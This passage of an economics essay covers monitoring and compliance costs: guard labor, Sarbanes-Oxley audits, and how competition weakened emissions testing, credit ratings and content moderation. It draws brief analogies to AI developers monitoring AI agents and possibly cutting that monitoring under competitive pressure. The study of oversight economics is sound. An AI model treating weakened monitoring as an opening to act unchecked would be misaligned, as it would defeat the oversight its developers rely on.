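Part of the growth may be work that people used to do unpaid. The estimate leaves out the ten weekends a family spends looking for a house, but if the family hires an agent to look instead, it includes the agent's fee, so the total rises even though nobody has done any more searching. Wallis and North acknowledge this limit and say they measure only the services that people buy.

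They were also unsure where guarding belongs. A lock on a Manhattan door protects property, but nobody is exchanging anything. They gave the example of someone on a desert island who needs a lock because a clever monkey has learned to open the door. They still included police and guards because they felt uncomfortable leaving them out.

Economists disagree about whether this work makes a country better off. Wallis and North call it productive in the sense that people pay for it only when they expect the benefit to exceed the cost. Bowles and Jayadev suggest treating at least some of it like wear and tear on machines, as a cost to subtract before calculating what a country has to live on. Wallis and North (1988) took up the same question for transaction costs. The two pairs agree on much of the arithmetic, and both count foremen in their totals.

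### How much of this work is monitoring

Only part of a supervisor's work is monitoring. A foreman who notices a badly fitted door and sends it back is monitoring, but may also show the worker how to fit the next one and order a better tool. Bowles and Jayadev found indirect evidence that this other work matters. In countries with incomes above $10,000 per person, there were about 20% more supervisors than unemployed people, while poorer countries had only half as many supervisors as unemployed people. They found this difference puzzling, and suggested that supervisors in rich countries may do more training and problem solving because the work is more skilled.

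Supervisors made up 15.7% of the American labor force in the 2002 count. If they spent a quarter of their time checking other people's work, that checking would take up about 4% of the country's labor. If they spent half their time on it, it would take up about 8%. Both fractions of their time are assumptions. Cieplinski (2018) notes in *Supervision and Work Content* that economists lack direct measures of supervision, which has made it hard to test whether firms trade it off against wages.

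Econlib objects that if supervisors only took output from workers, a firm with fewer supervisors could make more money, and workers could do better by becoming their own bosses. In Bowles and Jayadev's model, though, supervision raises output, because people work harder when someone may catch them slacking. A firm that got rid of its supervisors would save their wages but lose some of that effort.

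American truckers who owned their trucks paid for their own fuel and repairs, so they had a good reason not to speed. Company drivers liked to drive faster and take longer breaks, at the company's expense. Owner-operators therefore competed successfully with company fleets on the routes where drivers' and companies' interests conflicted most, which fits Econlib's argument. In the 1980s, trucking companies began installing trip recorders, which stored a truck's speed and idle time for the company to read afterward. The recorders didn't help dispatchers coordinate deliveries, so their only purpose was monitoring. Company drivers slowed down, and owner-operators lost a significant share of the market to company fleets.

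In that case competition spread monitoring instead of removing it, because the recorders saved the companies more in fuel and repairs than they cost. Slower trucks are presumably also safer for other people on the road, but the savings alone gave the companies enough reason to use the recorders. The guard labor figures leave out this monitoring because Bowles and Jayadev could not count the workers who built the recorders. As firms replace human supervisors with machines, a count of people will leave out more of the monitoring.

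Police, courts and armed forces survive competition because every company has to pay for them through taxes. The large postwar share of public guard labor is therefore not evidence that firms would buy monitoring on their own.

The international differences are harder to interpret. Sweden and the United States have sold cars and machinery in the same markets for decades, yet the United States has had more than twice Sweden's share of guard labor. So competition between countries hasn't forced them toward a single level of supervision. But a Swedish manufacturer may pay higher wages or taxes where an American one pays more managers, and exchange rates can offset a cost that all of a country's exporters share. Neither offset helps a company whose domestic rival pays the same wages but employs half as many supervisors.

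Employers can also choose between supervising people more closely and paying them more. If Jayadev and Bowles are right about continental Europe, some countries keep supervision low partly because workers have more to gain from cooperating. A company can't offer AI agents higher pay, but it can train them differently or restrict what they can do. If those methods are unreliable, it may need more monitoring per unit of work than a Swedish factory does.

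## What firms spend on compliance, audit and internal control

Guard labor statistics count people by occupation, so they miss the checking that people do as a small part of other jobs, such as a payroll manager making sure that overtime records satisfy the law or an engineer writing an emissions report. This kind of work cost firms in the United States at least $79 billion in 2014.

Compliance covers more than monitoring, since firms also have to file forms, train staff and buy equipment. Firms do most of this work because a government requires it of them and their rivals, so their spending is weak evidence of what a firm would pay for if its rivals didn't have to.

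### Finding compliance work in the payroll

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, estimated the cost of compliance from what firms pay their staff. They took a government database that divides occupations into 19,636 tasks and searched the task descriptions for "regulation" and its variants, then for 34 other terms such as "statutes" and "ordinances". They read the matches and removed mistakes, such as "codes" that meant computer programs, which left 829 tasks. They counted each task fully or in part, depending on how clearly it concerned regulation.

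They then averaged the tasks in each occupation, giving more weight to the important ones, to estimate how much of the job is compliance. Even compliance officers spend only 34.3% of their time on it by the strictest definition, because the job includes other work. The last step brings in pay:

compliance share of the wage bill = sum of (compliance share of each occupation × pay in that occupation) / total pay

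Suppose a firm pays its staff $2 million a year, including $80,000 for a compliance officer, the only employee with regulatory tasks. About $27,400 of the officer's salary pays for compliance work, which is 1.4% of the firm's wage bill.

The pay data come from a federal survey of about 1.2 million workplaces. Between 2002 and 2014, the average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance by the strict definition, and 3.33% by a broad one that includes tax compliance. In a 40-hour week, that is between half an hour and 80 minutes per employee. The national total for 2014 depends on what it includes:

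| What the total includes | Cost in 2014 |
|---|---|
| Strict definition, without law firms, accountants and similar businesses | $79 billion |
| Strict definition, all private workplaces | $103 billion |
| Broad definition, all private workplaces | $239 billion |
| Broad definition, plus equipment | $289 billion |

American businesses owed $353 billion in income taxes that year, so compliance, by the broadest count, cost them about four-fifths as much.

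By the strict definition, the cost grew about 1% a year after inflation, roughly half as fast as the economy. The text of the rules has grown faster. Kenan Institute's *Up to Code* notes that federal regulations contained about 400,000 words such as "shall" and "must" in the 1970s and contain more than 1.1 million today. But word counts are a poor guide to cost. One widely used count rose for oil and gas companies after a 2005 law exempted them from some environmental rules.

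The payroll method leaves out several costs. Firms also pay outside lawyers and accountants, build structures such as reinforced walls, and spend time learning new rules. Some give up profitable investments because they fear what regulators may do. Industry surveys suggest that staff pay makes up 93.9% of compliance costs in finance but only 68.4% in manufacturing. If the manufacturing survey is right, a manufacturer's full compliance cost is about one and a half times what it pays its own staff for compliance work.

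Another limitation, which matters more for monitoring, is that the method assumes people in the same occupation spend the same share of their time on compliance at every firm. If a manager tells a safety engineer to skip half the inspections and work on production instead, the estimate doesn't change. It can show that a firm now employs fewer compliance staff, but not that the remaining staff check less.

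### Paperwork hours

The economist Joseph Kalmenovitz estimated that federal paperwork took 292 billion hours between 1980 and 2020, according to the Kenan Institute. That was 3.2% of all working hours in an average year. People filled in 2.24 trillion forms over that period, at about eight minutes each on average.

The 3.2% figure is close to the broad payroll estimate of 3.33% but doesn't confirm it. Kalmenovitz counted only federal paperwork, while the payroll estimate includes state and local rules and a lot of work that involves no forms. The paperwork figure also relies on federal agencies' own estimates of how long their forms take. The agencies' totals include personal income tax returns, which took an estimated 2.7 billion hours in 2011. If Kalmenovitz left those hours in, 3.2% is too high for firms alone.

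Trebbi and colleagues excluded personal returns before comparing the agencies' hours with their own results. Their strict definition gave about half of the agencies' total, and their broad definition gave 121% of it. A fair estimate for the whole economy therefore seems to be between 1% and 4% of working time, although the methods can't narrow it much further.

### How spending follows the rules

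Firms in Trebbi and colleagues' model hire compliance staff only to avoid fines. Suppose the rules call for N compliance workers and a firm employs R of them at a wage of w. An inspector comes with probability p, and the fine is N/R, so it grows as the firm falls further short. The firm's cheapest choice is

R = √(pN / w)

With everything else fixed, a regulator has to inspect a firm four times as often to double its compliance staff. Doubling what the rules demand raises the staff by only about 41%.

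Real firms also devote more of their payroll to compliance when they face stricter rules. After Congress restricted credit card fees in 2009, the share of pay going to compliance work rose sharply at card issuers and stayed flat at other lenders. After regulators tightened quality standards in 2008, it rose at drug manufacturers but not at other chemical companies.

The oil and gas industry is more revealing because its rules were loosened before they were tightened. After the 2005 law, the share of pay that went to compliance work fell sharply compared with industries that buy oil and gas. It rose again after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, when the government imposed new rules. Oil companies had much the same equipment and workers to protect after 2005 as before, so a good part of the earlier spending was probably meant to satisfy regulators. But some of it may have gone to paperwork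 that prevented no accidents, so the fall in spending doesn't show how much less safe the industry became.

Some industries spend far more than average on compliance. NBER's *Tracking the Cost of Complying with Government Regulation* (2023) puts this spending at 3.9% of pay in transit and ground transportation, 3.3% in investment funds and similar businesses, and 2.3% in chemical manufacturing.

Banks have also hired heavily. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told shareholders in 2014 that the bank would add 13,000 employees over three years for regulation, compliance and control, equal to about 5% of its workforce of roughly 250,000. Dimon had a reason to stress the burden of regulation, and some of those employees presumably prevented losses that the bank would have suffered. But the hiring shows how much checking a large, profitable firm can add in a short time when regulators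 demand it.

Firms in the same industry still differ widely in the share of payroll they spend on compliance. Industry accounts for 36% of the variation between workplaces and state for only 0.1%, while most of the rest is unexplained. The typical workplace spends less than 1% of its payroll on compliance, and a few spend more than 10%. Some of these differences reflect size, or products that face different rules, but competition hasn't pushed firms in an industry toward a common level.

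### Why mid-sized firms pay the most

The share of the wage bill that firms spend on compliance rises with firm size up to about 500 employees, then falls. By the strict definition, it is about 1.1% at the smallest firms and 1.7% at firms with around 500 employees. The share at these mid-sized firms is about 47% higher than at the smallest firms and about 18% higher than at the largest.

The share spent on compliance first rises as firms get larger, because governments exempt small firms from many rules. It then falls because large firms can afford specialists, who handle the work more efficiently than managers who do it occasionally. The part of compliance spending that goes to specialists almost triples between firms with 50 employees and firms with 5,000.

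Small firms might also spend less because inspectors rarely visit them. To test this, Trebbi and colleagues divided tasks into those that firms expand when rules demand more and those that they expand when enforcement increases. They measured demands by the hours that federal agencies said compliance would take, and enforcement by the number of the agencies' regulatory staff. Tasks related to the rules' demands accounted for 0.55 of the 0.57 percentage point difference between the smallest firms and firms with about 500 employees. Spending on enforcement-related tasks hardly changed with firm size. The split is approximate because about a third of the tasks didn't fit clearly into either group, and the researchers divided these equally between the two.

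The real peak may be higher than the payroll estimate suggests. In 14 million job advertisements, mid-sized firms asked for more regulatory skills than small or large firms, even for the same occupation.

### What Section 404 requires

The best-documented case of compulsory checking inside firms is Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It covers internal control over financial reporting, the checks that keep a company's accounts accurate. For example, one employee may approve a payment and another record it, so that neither can hide a theft alone.

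Section 404(a) makes managers responsible for these checks. In every annual report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, they have to state whether the checks work. If they find a material weakness, a gap serious enough to let a significant error into the accounts, they can't call the checks effective.

Section 404(b) also requires the company's outside auditor to test the controls and report whether managers' assessment is right. This takes more work than an ordinary audit because the auditor must examine how the controls are designed and whether staff follow them, including controls that an audit of the accounts alone would skip. Every public company has to follow 404(a), but many are now exempt from 404(b).

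### What it costs companies of different sizes

Auditors don't charge separately for the outside check, so researchers must estimate its price. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposal to exempt more companies, repeats the agency's 2019 estimate of $210,000 per company per year and cites a lower one of about $100,000, or 8.8% of audit fees.

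*Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2020 and 2022. The median company's audit fees rose by $219,000, or 13%, in the year it lost the exemption. They had already risen by $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies pay auditors to test their controls early, and they rose by $47,000 the year after. The companies were also growing, which raises audit fees, but after allowing for revenue GAO found that costs were still 19% higher without the exemption. GAO cautions that its sample doesn't represent all public companies.

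The check cost more when it was new. According to one estimate cited by GAO, audit fees between 2004 and 2007 rose by more than 50% in a company's first year of compliance, compared with about 8% at companies already complying. Regulators simplified the auditing standard in 2007, and SEC staff later found that costs had fallen significantly.

People disagree about whether these costs have risen since then. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing the company's controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, while its audit fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The board that oversees auditors replied that its standard hadn't changed since 2007. Fees at the companies in GAO's sample were fairly flat from 2019 to 2023.

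Companies also pay for their own part of the work. In 2023, a survey by the consulting firm Protiviti found that companies with revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million on it, while those with more than $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. That is between 0.01% and 0.13% of revenue for the first group and less than 0.02% for the second.

The share of revenue is much larger for small companies. An outside check costing $210,000 would take 0.2% of revenue at a company with $100 million in annual sales, and 1% at one with $20 million. A biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would double its audit fees to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs. Many such companies have almost no revenue, so the money would come out of their research budgets.

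The SEC cites research that compares small companies that had to get the outside check with exempt companies of similar size. This avoids comparing large companies with small ones, which can mislead because they differ in many other ways. Audit costs rose significantly at the companies that had to comply, and their stock returns were lower. Investors apparently thought the check cost more than it was worth for companies this small.

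### A growing list of exemptions

Congress and the SEC have repeatedly narrowed the requirement that outside auditors check companies' internal controls. Whether the requirement applies depends on a company's size, measured mainly by public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold.

| Year | Change to the outside check |
|---|---|
| 2003–2009 | The SEC postpones it several times for companies with a float below $75 million |
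| 2010 | Congress exempts those companies permanently |
| 2012 | Congress exempts most newly public companies for up to five years |
| 2020 | The SEC exempts companies with revenue below $100 million and a float below $700 million |
| 2026 | The SEC proposes to keep it only for companies with a float of at least $2 billion that have filed reports for at least five years |

In 2011, SEC staff studied companies with floats between $75 million and $250 million and advised against extending exemptions to them. According to Insurance Journal's *SEC* (2011), the staff found no specific evidence that the savings would "justify the loss of investor protections", or that changing the rule would lead more companies to sell shares to the public.

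The 2026 proposal would exempt another 1,596 companies, about 60% of those that now need the check. At $210,000 each, they would save about $335 million a year, and probably more, since audit fees rise with company size. The SEC argues that investors would lose little, because the companies that would still face the full rules account for 93.5% of all public float. The proposal was still pending at the end of October 2026.

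The SEC's main reason is a kind of competition, since a company can avoid Section 404 altogether by staying private. The number of companies filing domestic reports with the SEC fell from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024. If the rule drives companies away, investors lose both the outside check and the public accounts. But the SEC acknowledges research that attributes the decline to other causes, such as mergers and the growth of private funding. GAO couldn't tell whether the 2012 exemption had led more companies to go public, because Congress relaxed several other rules in the same law.

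Georgiev (2026), a law professor who wrote to the SEC to oppose the proposal, notes that some newly exempt companies would be huge. GE Vernova has a float of $144 billion, revenue of about $38 billion and 75,000 employees. It would qualify because it separated from General Electric less than five years ago, even though it already pays for the outside check. If the check cost $5 million a year, that would be just over 0.01% of the company's revenue. The cost of compliance therefore can't be much of a reason to exempt GE Vernova, although it is a good reason to exempt a small biotechnology company.

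All of these changes keep managers' own assessment and remove only the independent test of it. An AI company could similarly keep its monitor running but stop paying outsiders to test it.

### What happened to the quality of accounts

If the outside check prevents serious errors, exempt companies should have to correct their accounts more often. SEC figures for 2014 to 2016 give only partial support for this:

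| Type of company | Outside check required? | Share that made a material correction per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small, excluding newly public | No | 2.5% |
| Mid-sized, excluding newly public | Yes | 2.7% |
| Large | Yes | 1.5% |
| Newly public | No | 4.0% |

The small exempt companies did about as well as the mid-sized ones that had the check, but many small companies have little revenue and so have less to get wrong. The newly public companies did worst, perhaps because they are young.

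Later figures look worse for exempt companies. They made up 49% of companies but 77% of those correcting their accounts in 2021. That year was unusual because many of the corrections came from shell companies set up to buy other businesses, but exempt companies still accounted for 62% of corrections in 2023.

The 2020 exemption allows a better comparison because it removed the check for some companies but not others. The SEC cites research that found no significant decline in the quality of the newly exempt companies' controls or accounts. This is the strongest evidence that the outside check can be removed without much harm, at least for companies with low revenue. But errors can take years to surface, and these companies had recently been checked, so their controls may get worse only gradually.

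Auditors also miss many problems. GAO reports that among companies that later corrected their accounts, auditors had warned of weak controls beforehand in only 34% of cases. In the other 66%, auditors had given a favorable opinion, which they revised after the problem became public. Removing a check has less effect if it often fails to catch problems. Audits may still do some good, because managers who expect an audit are likely to fix weaknesses first. Several audit committee members told GAO that the outside check made their companies more disciplined.

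Few companies pay for an outside audit of their internal controls when they don't have to. In 2024, fewer than 6% of exempt companies chose to get one, and the share was about as low between 2005 and 2011. So for most of them, the losses an audit would prevent and any extra trust from investors weren't worth the cost. The SEC warns that companies may ignore benefits to people outside the company, such as greater confidence in the stock market as a whole.

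Exempt companies still need an audit of their accounts and an assessment by their managers, so they are declining only an additional check. They are also mostly small, and the check is expensive for them. Their choice therefore doesn't show that companies would drop all internal control if the law allowed it. If the 2026 proposal takes effect, we will see whether large companies keep paying for a check that costs them almost nothing relative to their sales.

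### Whether fixed costs protect large firms

A fixed cost favors large firms because they can spread it over more sales. If Section 404's outside check applied to every company, it would take 1% of revenue from a company with $20 million in sales and a tiny fraction of 1% from a company with $10 billion. Exemptions remove much of this advantage because the smallest companies don't pay for the check. The burden relative to sales is heaviest for companies just large enough to need it.

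Compliance spending as a whole follows a similar pattern. By the strict payroll estimate, the share of the wage bill that goes to compliance is about a quarter of a percentage point lower at the largest firms than at firms with about 500 employees. If pay is 30% of revenue, the difference is about 8 cents per $100 of sales, which gives the largest firms little protection against a mid-sized rival. The smallest firms spend an even smaller share of their wage bill on compliance than the largest do.

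Large firms have a bigger advantage where several regulators oversee the same activity. Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova found that such overlap discourages new firms from entering and makes small firms more likely to close, according to the Kenan Institute.

Fixed costs also don't protect a large firm from competition with other large firms. Two big AI developers can both afford to have staff on call around the clock, and either could still gain a little by cutting those staff. An exemption for small developers would help them survive, but the lightest rules would then apply to the developers with the fewest people to watch their agents.

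### The costs side by side

These percentages have different bases, so they aren't directly comparable. At a firm where pay makes up a third of all costs, for example, 3.33% of the wage bill is 1.1% of total costs. Some of the costs also overlap, because the payroll estimates include a company's own staff who work on Section 404, though not its auditor's fees.

| Cost | Amount | Base | Year | Source |
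|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance staff, strict definition | 1.34% | Average firm's wage bill | 2002–2014 | Trebbi and colleagues |
| Compliance staff, broad definition | 3.33% | Average firm's wage bill | 2002–2014 | Trebbi and colleagues |
| Compliance staff in transit and ground transportation | 3.9% | Wage bill | 2002–2014 | NBER |
| Compliance staff in investment funds and similar businesses | 3.3% | Wage bill | 2002–2014 | NBER |
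| Federal paperwork | 3.2% | Working hours | 1980–2020 | Kenan Institute |
| New compliance and control staff at JPMorgan Chase | 13,000 people, about 5% | The bank's workforce | 2012–2014 | Trebbi and colleagues |
| Outside check under Section 404(b) | $210,000 a year | Per company | 2019 | SEC |
| Rise in audit fees after losing the exemption | $219,000, or 13% | Company's audit fees | 2020–2022 | GAO |
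| Internal Section 404 work, revenue of $1–10 billion | 0.01–0.13% | Revenue | 2023 | GAO |
| Internal Section 404 work, revenue above $10 billion | Less than 0.02% | Revenue | 2023 | GAO |

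## When competition has weakened monitoring in other industries

Compliance figures show how much checking firms do under a given set of rules, but not how that changes when firms face more competition. A few studies can help show this by comparing places or industries where competition grew with others where it changed little. In the clearest cases, the monitor is itself a business that has to win customers.

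### Emissions tests in New York

New York State licenses private garages to test cars for pollution and fixes the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages can't compete on price, and most drivers want a pass. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Most garages also do repairs, so losing a customer costs them far more than the test fee. Servicing and repairing one popular model cost about $2,200 a year, roughly half of it gross profit.

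The researchers analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010, and counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles. They controlled for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the neighborhood. Each extra rival raised a station's pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. About 7% of cars failed, so with each extra rival, a station passed roughly one in 80 of the cars it would otherwise have failed.

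The difference in results between older and newer cars suggests that the stations were cheating. The test reads a car's onboard computer, and a mechanic can erase the fault codes stored there. Erasing them also resets the car's self-checks, which take some driving to complete. The rules allowed two incomplete self-checks on cars from 2000 or earlier but only one on newer cars, so older cars were easier to pass dishonestly. An extra rival raised the pass rate of older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on newer ones.

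Competition also had little effect on luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. It had the most effect on new stations, which had few regular customers. An extra rival raised their pass rate by about 0.29 points, compared with 0.07 at established stations.

The researchers also looked at 442 stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, and so had no customers to lose. The pass rate at these stations fell by about 0.8 points for each nearby station, a much larger change than at ordinary garages. Something other than competition must explain that fall, which makes these stations a less convincing comparison group. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove cause and effect, because garages choose where to open.

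If no station had had a rival within 0.2 miles, at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure over the four years, an increase of only about 2%. That probably understates the effect of competition, since drivers can travel farther than that for an easier test. But earlier studies of an older type of test in California, Mexico and New York estimated that stations fraudulently passed 20 to 50% of the cars that should have failed. Much of the leniency may therefore come from letting drivers choose who tests them, even where the nearest rival is some distance away.

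In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, visited every station at least once, and revoked or suspended the licenses of 175 stations, about 2% of the total. That was evidently too few to remove the temptation.

### Car inspections in Sweden

Sweden tried to avoid this problem when it ended a state monopoly on car inspections. Inspection firms can set their own prices, and they can't do repairs or any other business, so they have no repair customers to protect. *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient* (Habte and Holm, 2022) examined 22.5 million inspections between 2010 and 2015 and found that competition still raised pass rates.

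An earlier version of the study, in Habte's thesis, *Essays on competition and consumer choice* (2018), put the increase at 0.43 to 0.86 percentage points for one more rival. Swedish inspections are stricter than New York's emissions tests, and close to 30% of cars fail. With one more rival, stations therefore passed about 1.5 to 3% of the cars that would otherwise have failed, at least as large a share as in New York.

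The study followed the same stations over time, so permanent differences between neighborhoods can't explain the result. It also used changes in local population to predict where new stations would open. This helps only if a growing population doesn't affect pass rates in some other way, for example by bringing newer cars to the area.

A higher pass rate doesn't always mean worse monitoring, though. Swedish stations also charge to reinspect cars that fail. In the study's model, a station earns more from each customer by failing more cars, and only the fear of losing customers restrains it. A station without rivals might therefore fail cars that deserve to pass, and some of the leniency that competition brought may have corrected that. Pass rates alone can't distinguish this correction from weaker monitoring. In New York, fraud is the better explanation because the effect was much larger for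 cars that were easy to cheat with.

### Credit ratings after Fitch grew

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its debts. The company that issues a bond pays for the rating, while investors use it for free. For decades Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated this business. Then Fitch expanded, and its share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Fitch's share grew much faster in some industries than in others.

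Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used those differences to show that the two older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch gained more of the market. An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share was associated with a rating one step higher for about one firm in five, or one in nine after adjusting for each firm's finances and fixed characteristics.

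Their ratings also became less informative. In one of the paper's estimates, firms rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms rated investment grade when Fitch's market share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high. Accounting figures predicted default equally well in both cases, so Fitch hadn't simply grown in industries where default was hard to foresee.

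Becker and Milbourn think the most likely cause is that competition makes a good reputation less valuable. Suppose a generous rating would earn an agency an extra $1 million but carry a 10% chance of a scandal that wipes out its future profits. On average, the agency earns more by rating honestly as long as those profits are worth more than $10 million. If a new rival reduces them from $12 million to $8 million, inflating the rating becomes more profitable, even though honest work costs no more than before.

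Researchers have since disagreed about whether this happened. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had already allowed for differences that stay the same over time, and had tried predicting Fitch's growth from its market share in 1995. But their result depends on how researchers adjust for industry, so it is weaker than its large default figures suggest.

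Hung, Kraft and colleagues (2019), in *Market Power and Credit Rating Standards*, found support for the original result outside the United States. In 2007 American regulators officially recognized a Japanese rating agency, and Moody's and S&P lost market share in Japan. Their ratings of Japanese firms then became more generous relative to their ratings of other Asia-Pacific firms. This is a better test than Fitch's growth because the American decision had nothing to do with how strictly the two agencies had been rating Japanese firms.

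The same study shows that strict ratings aren't necessarily accurate. Across 27 developed markets between 1994 and 2016, S&P's ratings fell by 2.6 steps in the United States and 4.3 elsewhere, after allowing for firms' finances and other conditions. Default rates didn't rise over that time, and in the United States they fell. Firms rated lower than their finances predicted went on to borrow less. A powerful agency may therefore protect its reputation by being too harsh, which harms sound companies that need to borrow.

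The evidence on government debt ratings is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that between 2000 and 2016, Moody's and S&P rated governments higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. Pressure from regulators weakened any tendency for agencies to win business with generous ratings.

### Nuclear plants that had more to lose

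Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved at American nuclear reactors that utilities sold to independent companies when states opened their electricity markets to competition. Many people had expected the owners to skimp on safety. About half of the country's reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold power at market prices, most of them around 2001. Hausman compared these reactors with the ones that utilities kept, before and after the sales.

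The sold reactors had fewer fires, fewer unplanned changes in power that signal a malfunction, and fewer serious enforcement actions by regulators. Their workers also received less radiation. Such events are rare, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but Hausman got similar results with several methods. Other researchers found that the sold reactors also generated much more electricity over the same period, more than 40 billion extra kilowatt-hours a year, and running more could have led to more accidents.

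Outages probably explain why both improved. A nuclear plant is expensive to build but cheap to run, so it loses a lot of money each day it is idle. Suppose a reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day and earns $30 on each after running costs. A 30-day shutdown would cost its owner $21.6 million, plus repairs. If better maintenance cut the yearly chance of such a shutdown from 30% to 10%, the owner could justify paying up to $4.3 million a year for it. A utility whose regulated prices rise with its costs has less reason to pay for that maintenance, because it can pass some of the loss on to customers.

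Selling power at market prices raised the loss that the owner bears, which is L in the rule for when a firm keeps monitoring. Competition reduced what the rating agencies stood to lose. This difference could explain why competition had opposite effects in the two industries.

Hausman stresses that the result depends on a regulator strong enough to shut unsafe plants. Without one, an owner who finds a worn part might postpone the repair to avoid the cost of an outage. An owner about to close a plant also has less future profit to protect by keeping it safe. And because liability is limited, no owner would pay the full cost of a catastrophe.

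The study can't measure the risk of a disaster directly. It assumes that plants with fewer small failures are less likely to have one, which is plausible but hard to check. The sales also changed the owners and the prices at the same time, so better managers may account for some of the improvement that Hausman attributes to market prices.

### Airlines under financial pressure

An airline pays for maintenance and training every month, but an accident may not happen for years. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines had more accidents and other safety incidents. The link was strongest for the smaller of these airlines.

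An airline can lose money because of a recession or bad management as well as competition, so low profits don't necessarily mean strong competition. Bad management could also cause accidents. The industry's average profits had no clear relation to accident rates, so the finding concerns weak airlines and doesn't show that flying became more dangerous whenever the industry had a bad year. When the United States deregulated air fares in 1978, many people worried that price competition would reduce safety along with other kinds of quality, Rose recounts, but accident rates kept falling.

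A later study by Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University (BYU), found a different pattern among 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU, the airlines were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% that an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. An airline close to its goal may have the most reason to make spending cuts that won't be noticed that year, although Madsen doubts that managers consciously cut safety to hit a target.

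The two results can both be true, because Rose compared more and less profitable airlines while Madsen compared airlines' results with their own goals. But together they rule out the idea that lower profits always mean less safety. If Madsen is right, a company that expects to barely meet its investors' targets may be more likely to cut monitoring than one already in crisis.

Passengers can do little to reward a careful airline. In a chapter on airline economics, Savage argues that market failures remove the incentive airlines would ordinarily have to offer different levels of safety, the way hotels offer different levels of comfort. As a result, the main airlines offer much the same level of safety.

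### Clinical trials that checked less

Drug companies have cut a large monitoring cost without an obvious loss of quality. For years they sent monitors to hospitals to check trial data against patients' medical records, often entry by entry. This work, called source data verification, could take a quarter or more of a trial's budget.

Checking clinical trial data against medical records corrected few errors. Sheetz and colleagues (2014) analyzed 1,168 trials in *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* and found that only 3.7% of entries changed after hospitals first submitted them. The checks against medical records accounted for changes to about 1.1% of entries, and many of those changes were too minor to affect a trial's result.

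In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration encouraged companies to focus their checks on the greatest risks instead. A company can verify the data that matter most, such as deaths and patients' consent, and use statistics to look for hospitals with odd results. Statistics can also reveal some fraud that visiting monitors would miss, because monitors compare the reported data with medical records, and the two will match if both are invented.

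In a German study, Brosteanu and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned hospitals to extensive monitoring or cheaper, risk-based monitoring. They reported that auditors later found serious problems about equally often in both groups, although extensive monitoring had taken more than twice as much time on site. This is better evidence than a low correction rate because it compares what went wrong under each kind of monitoring.

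Competition gave drug companies a reason to want cheaper trials, but a company also loses if bad data lead a regulator to reject its drug. They could save money on monitoring because checking everything had been a poor way to find serious errors. New York's garages still ran every test at the official price, but their tests caught fewer polluting cars. Spending records would have shown a large cut in monitoring for the clinical trials and none at the garages, where monitoring had weakened. The exemptions from Section 404 are also hard to judge by spending, because the money saved is much easier to measure than the errors missed.

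### Content moderation since 2022

Social media companies check users' posts for threats, fraud and other harmful material, and several have done less of it since 2022. Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, in October 2022 and dismissed about half its staff within weeks. In January 2024 Australia's eSafety Commissioner reported that the company had cut its trust and safety staff by about 30% worldwide and its safety engineers by about 80%. The company also took 20% longer to respond to users' reports about public posts and 75% longer to respond to those about direct messages.

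Competition is a poor explanation for most of this. Musk wanted looser rules on speech. He had also borrowed about $13 billion for the purchase, so the company needed to save money whatever its rivals did. Advertisers, who provided most of its revenue, disliked appearing beside offensive posts, and in July 2023 Musk said that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. An owner interested only in profit would probably have restored some of the moderation.

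Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, laid off more than 20,000 people in 2022 and 2023, when its growth had slowed and TikTok was taking users' time. Competition may well have contributed to the layoffs, but they covered the whole company, and outside contractors do some of its moderation.

Politics had more to do with Meta's changes in January 2025 than competition did. The company ended its fact-checking program in the United States and limited automated searches mainly to illegal material and other serious violations. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the recent elections a "cultural tipping point" and said the company would "catch less bad stuff" but also remove fewer innocent posts. Meta had made a profit of more than $60 billion in 2024, so it could easily have paid for the old system.

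Meta reported that mistaken removals in the United States fell by about half in early 2025, while bullying and harassment rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%. Whether monitoring got worse depends on how much weight one gives each kind of error, and Meta both sets the rules and counts the violations. There was also no similar company with unchanged monitoring to compare it with, so these cuts are much weaker evidence about competition than the studies of garages or reactors.

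### The conditions for erosion

The cases differ in who hires the monitor and who suffers if it fails:

| Case | Who chooses and pays the monitor | Does the payer want leniency? | When failure shows | Who bears most of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
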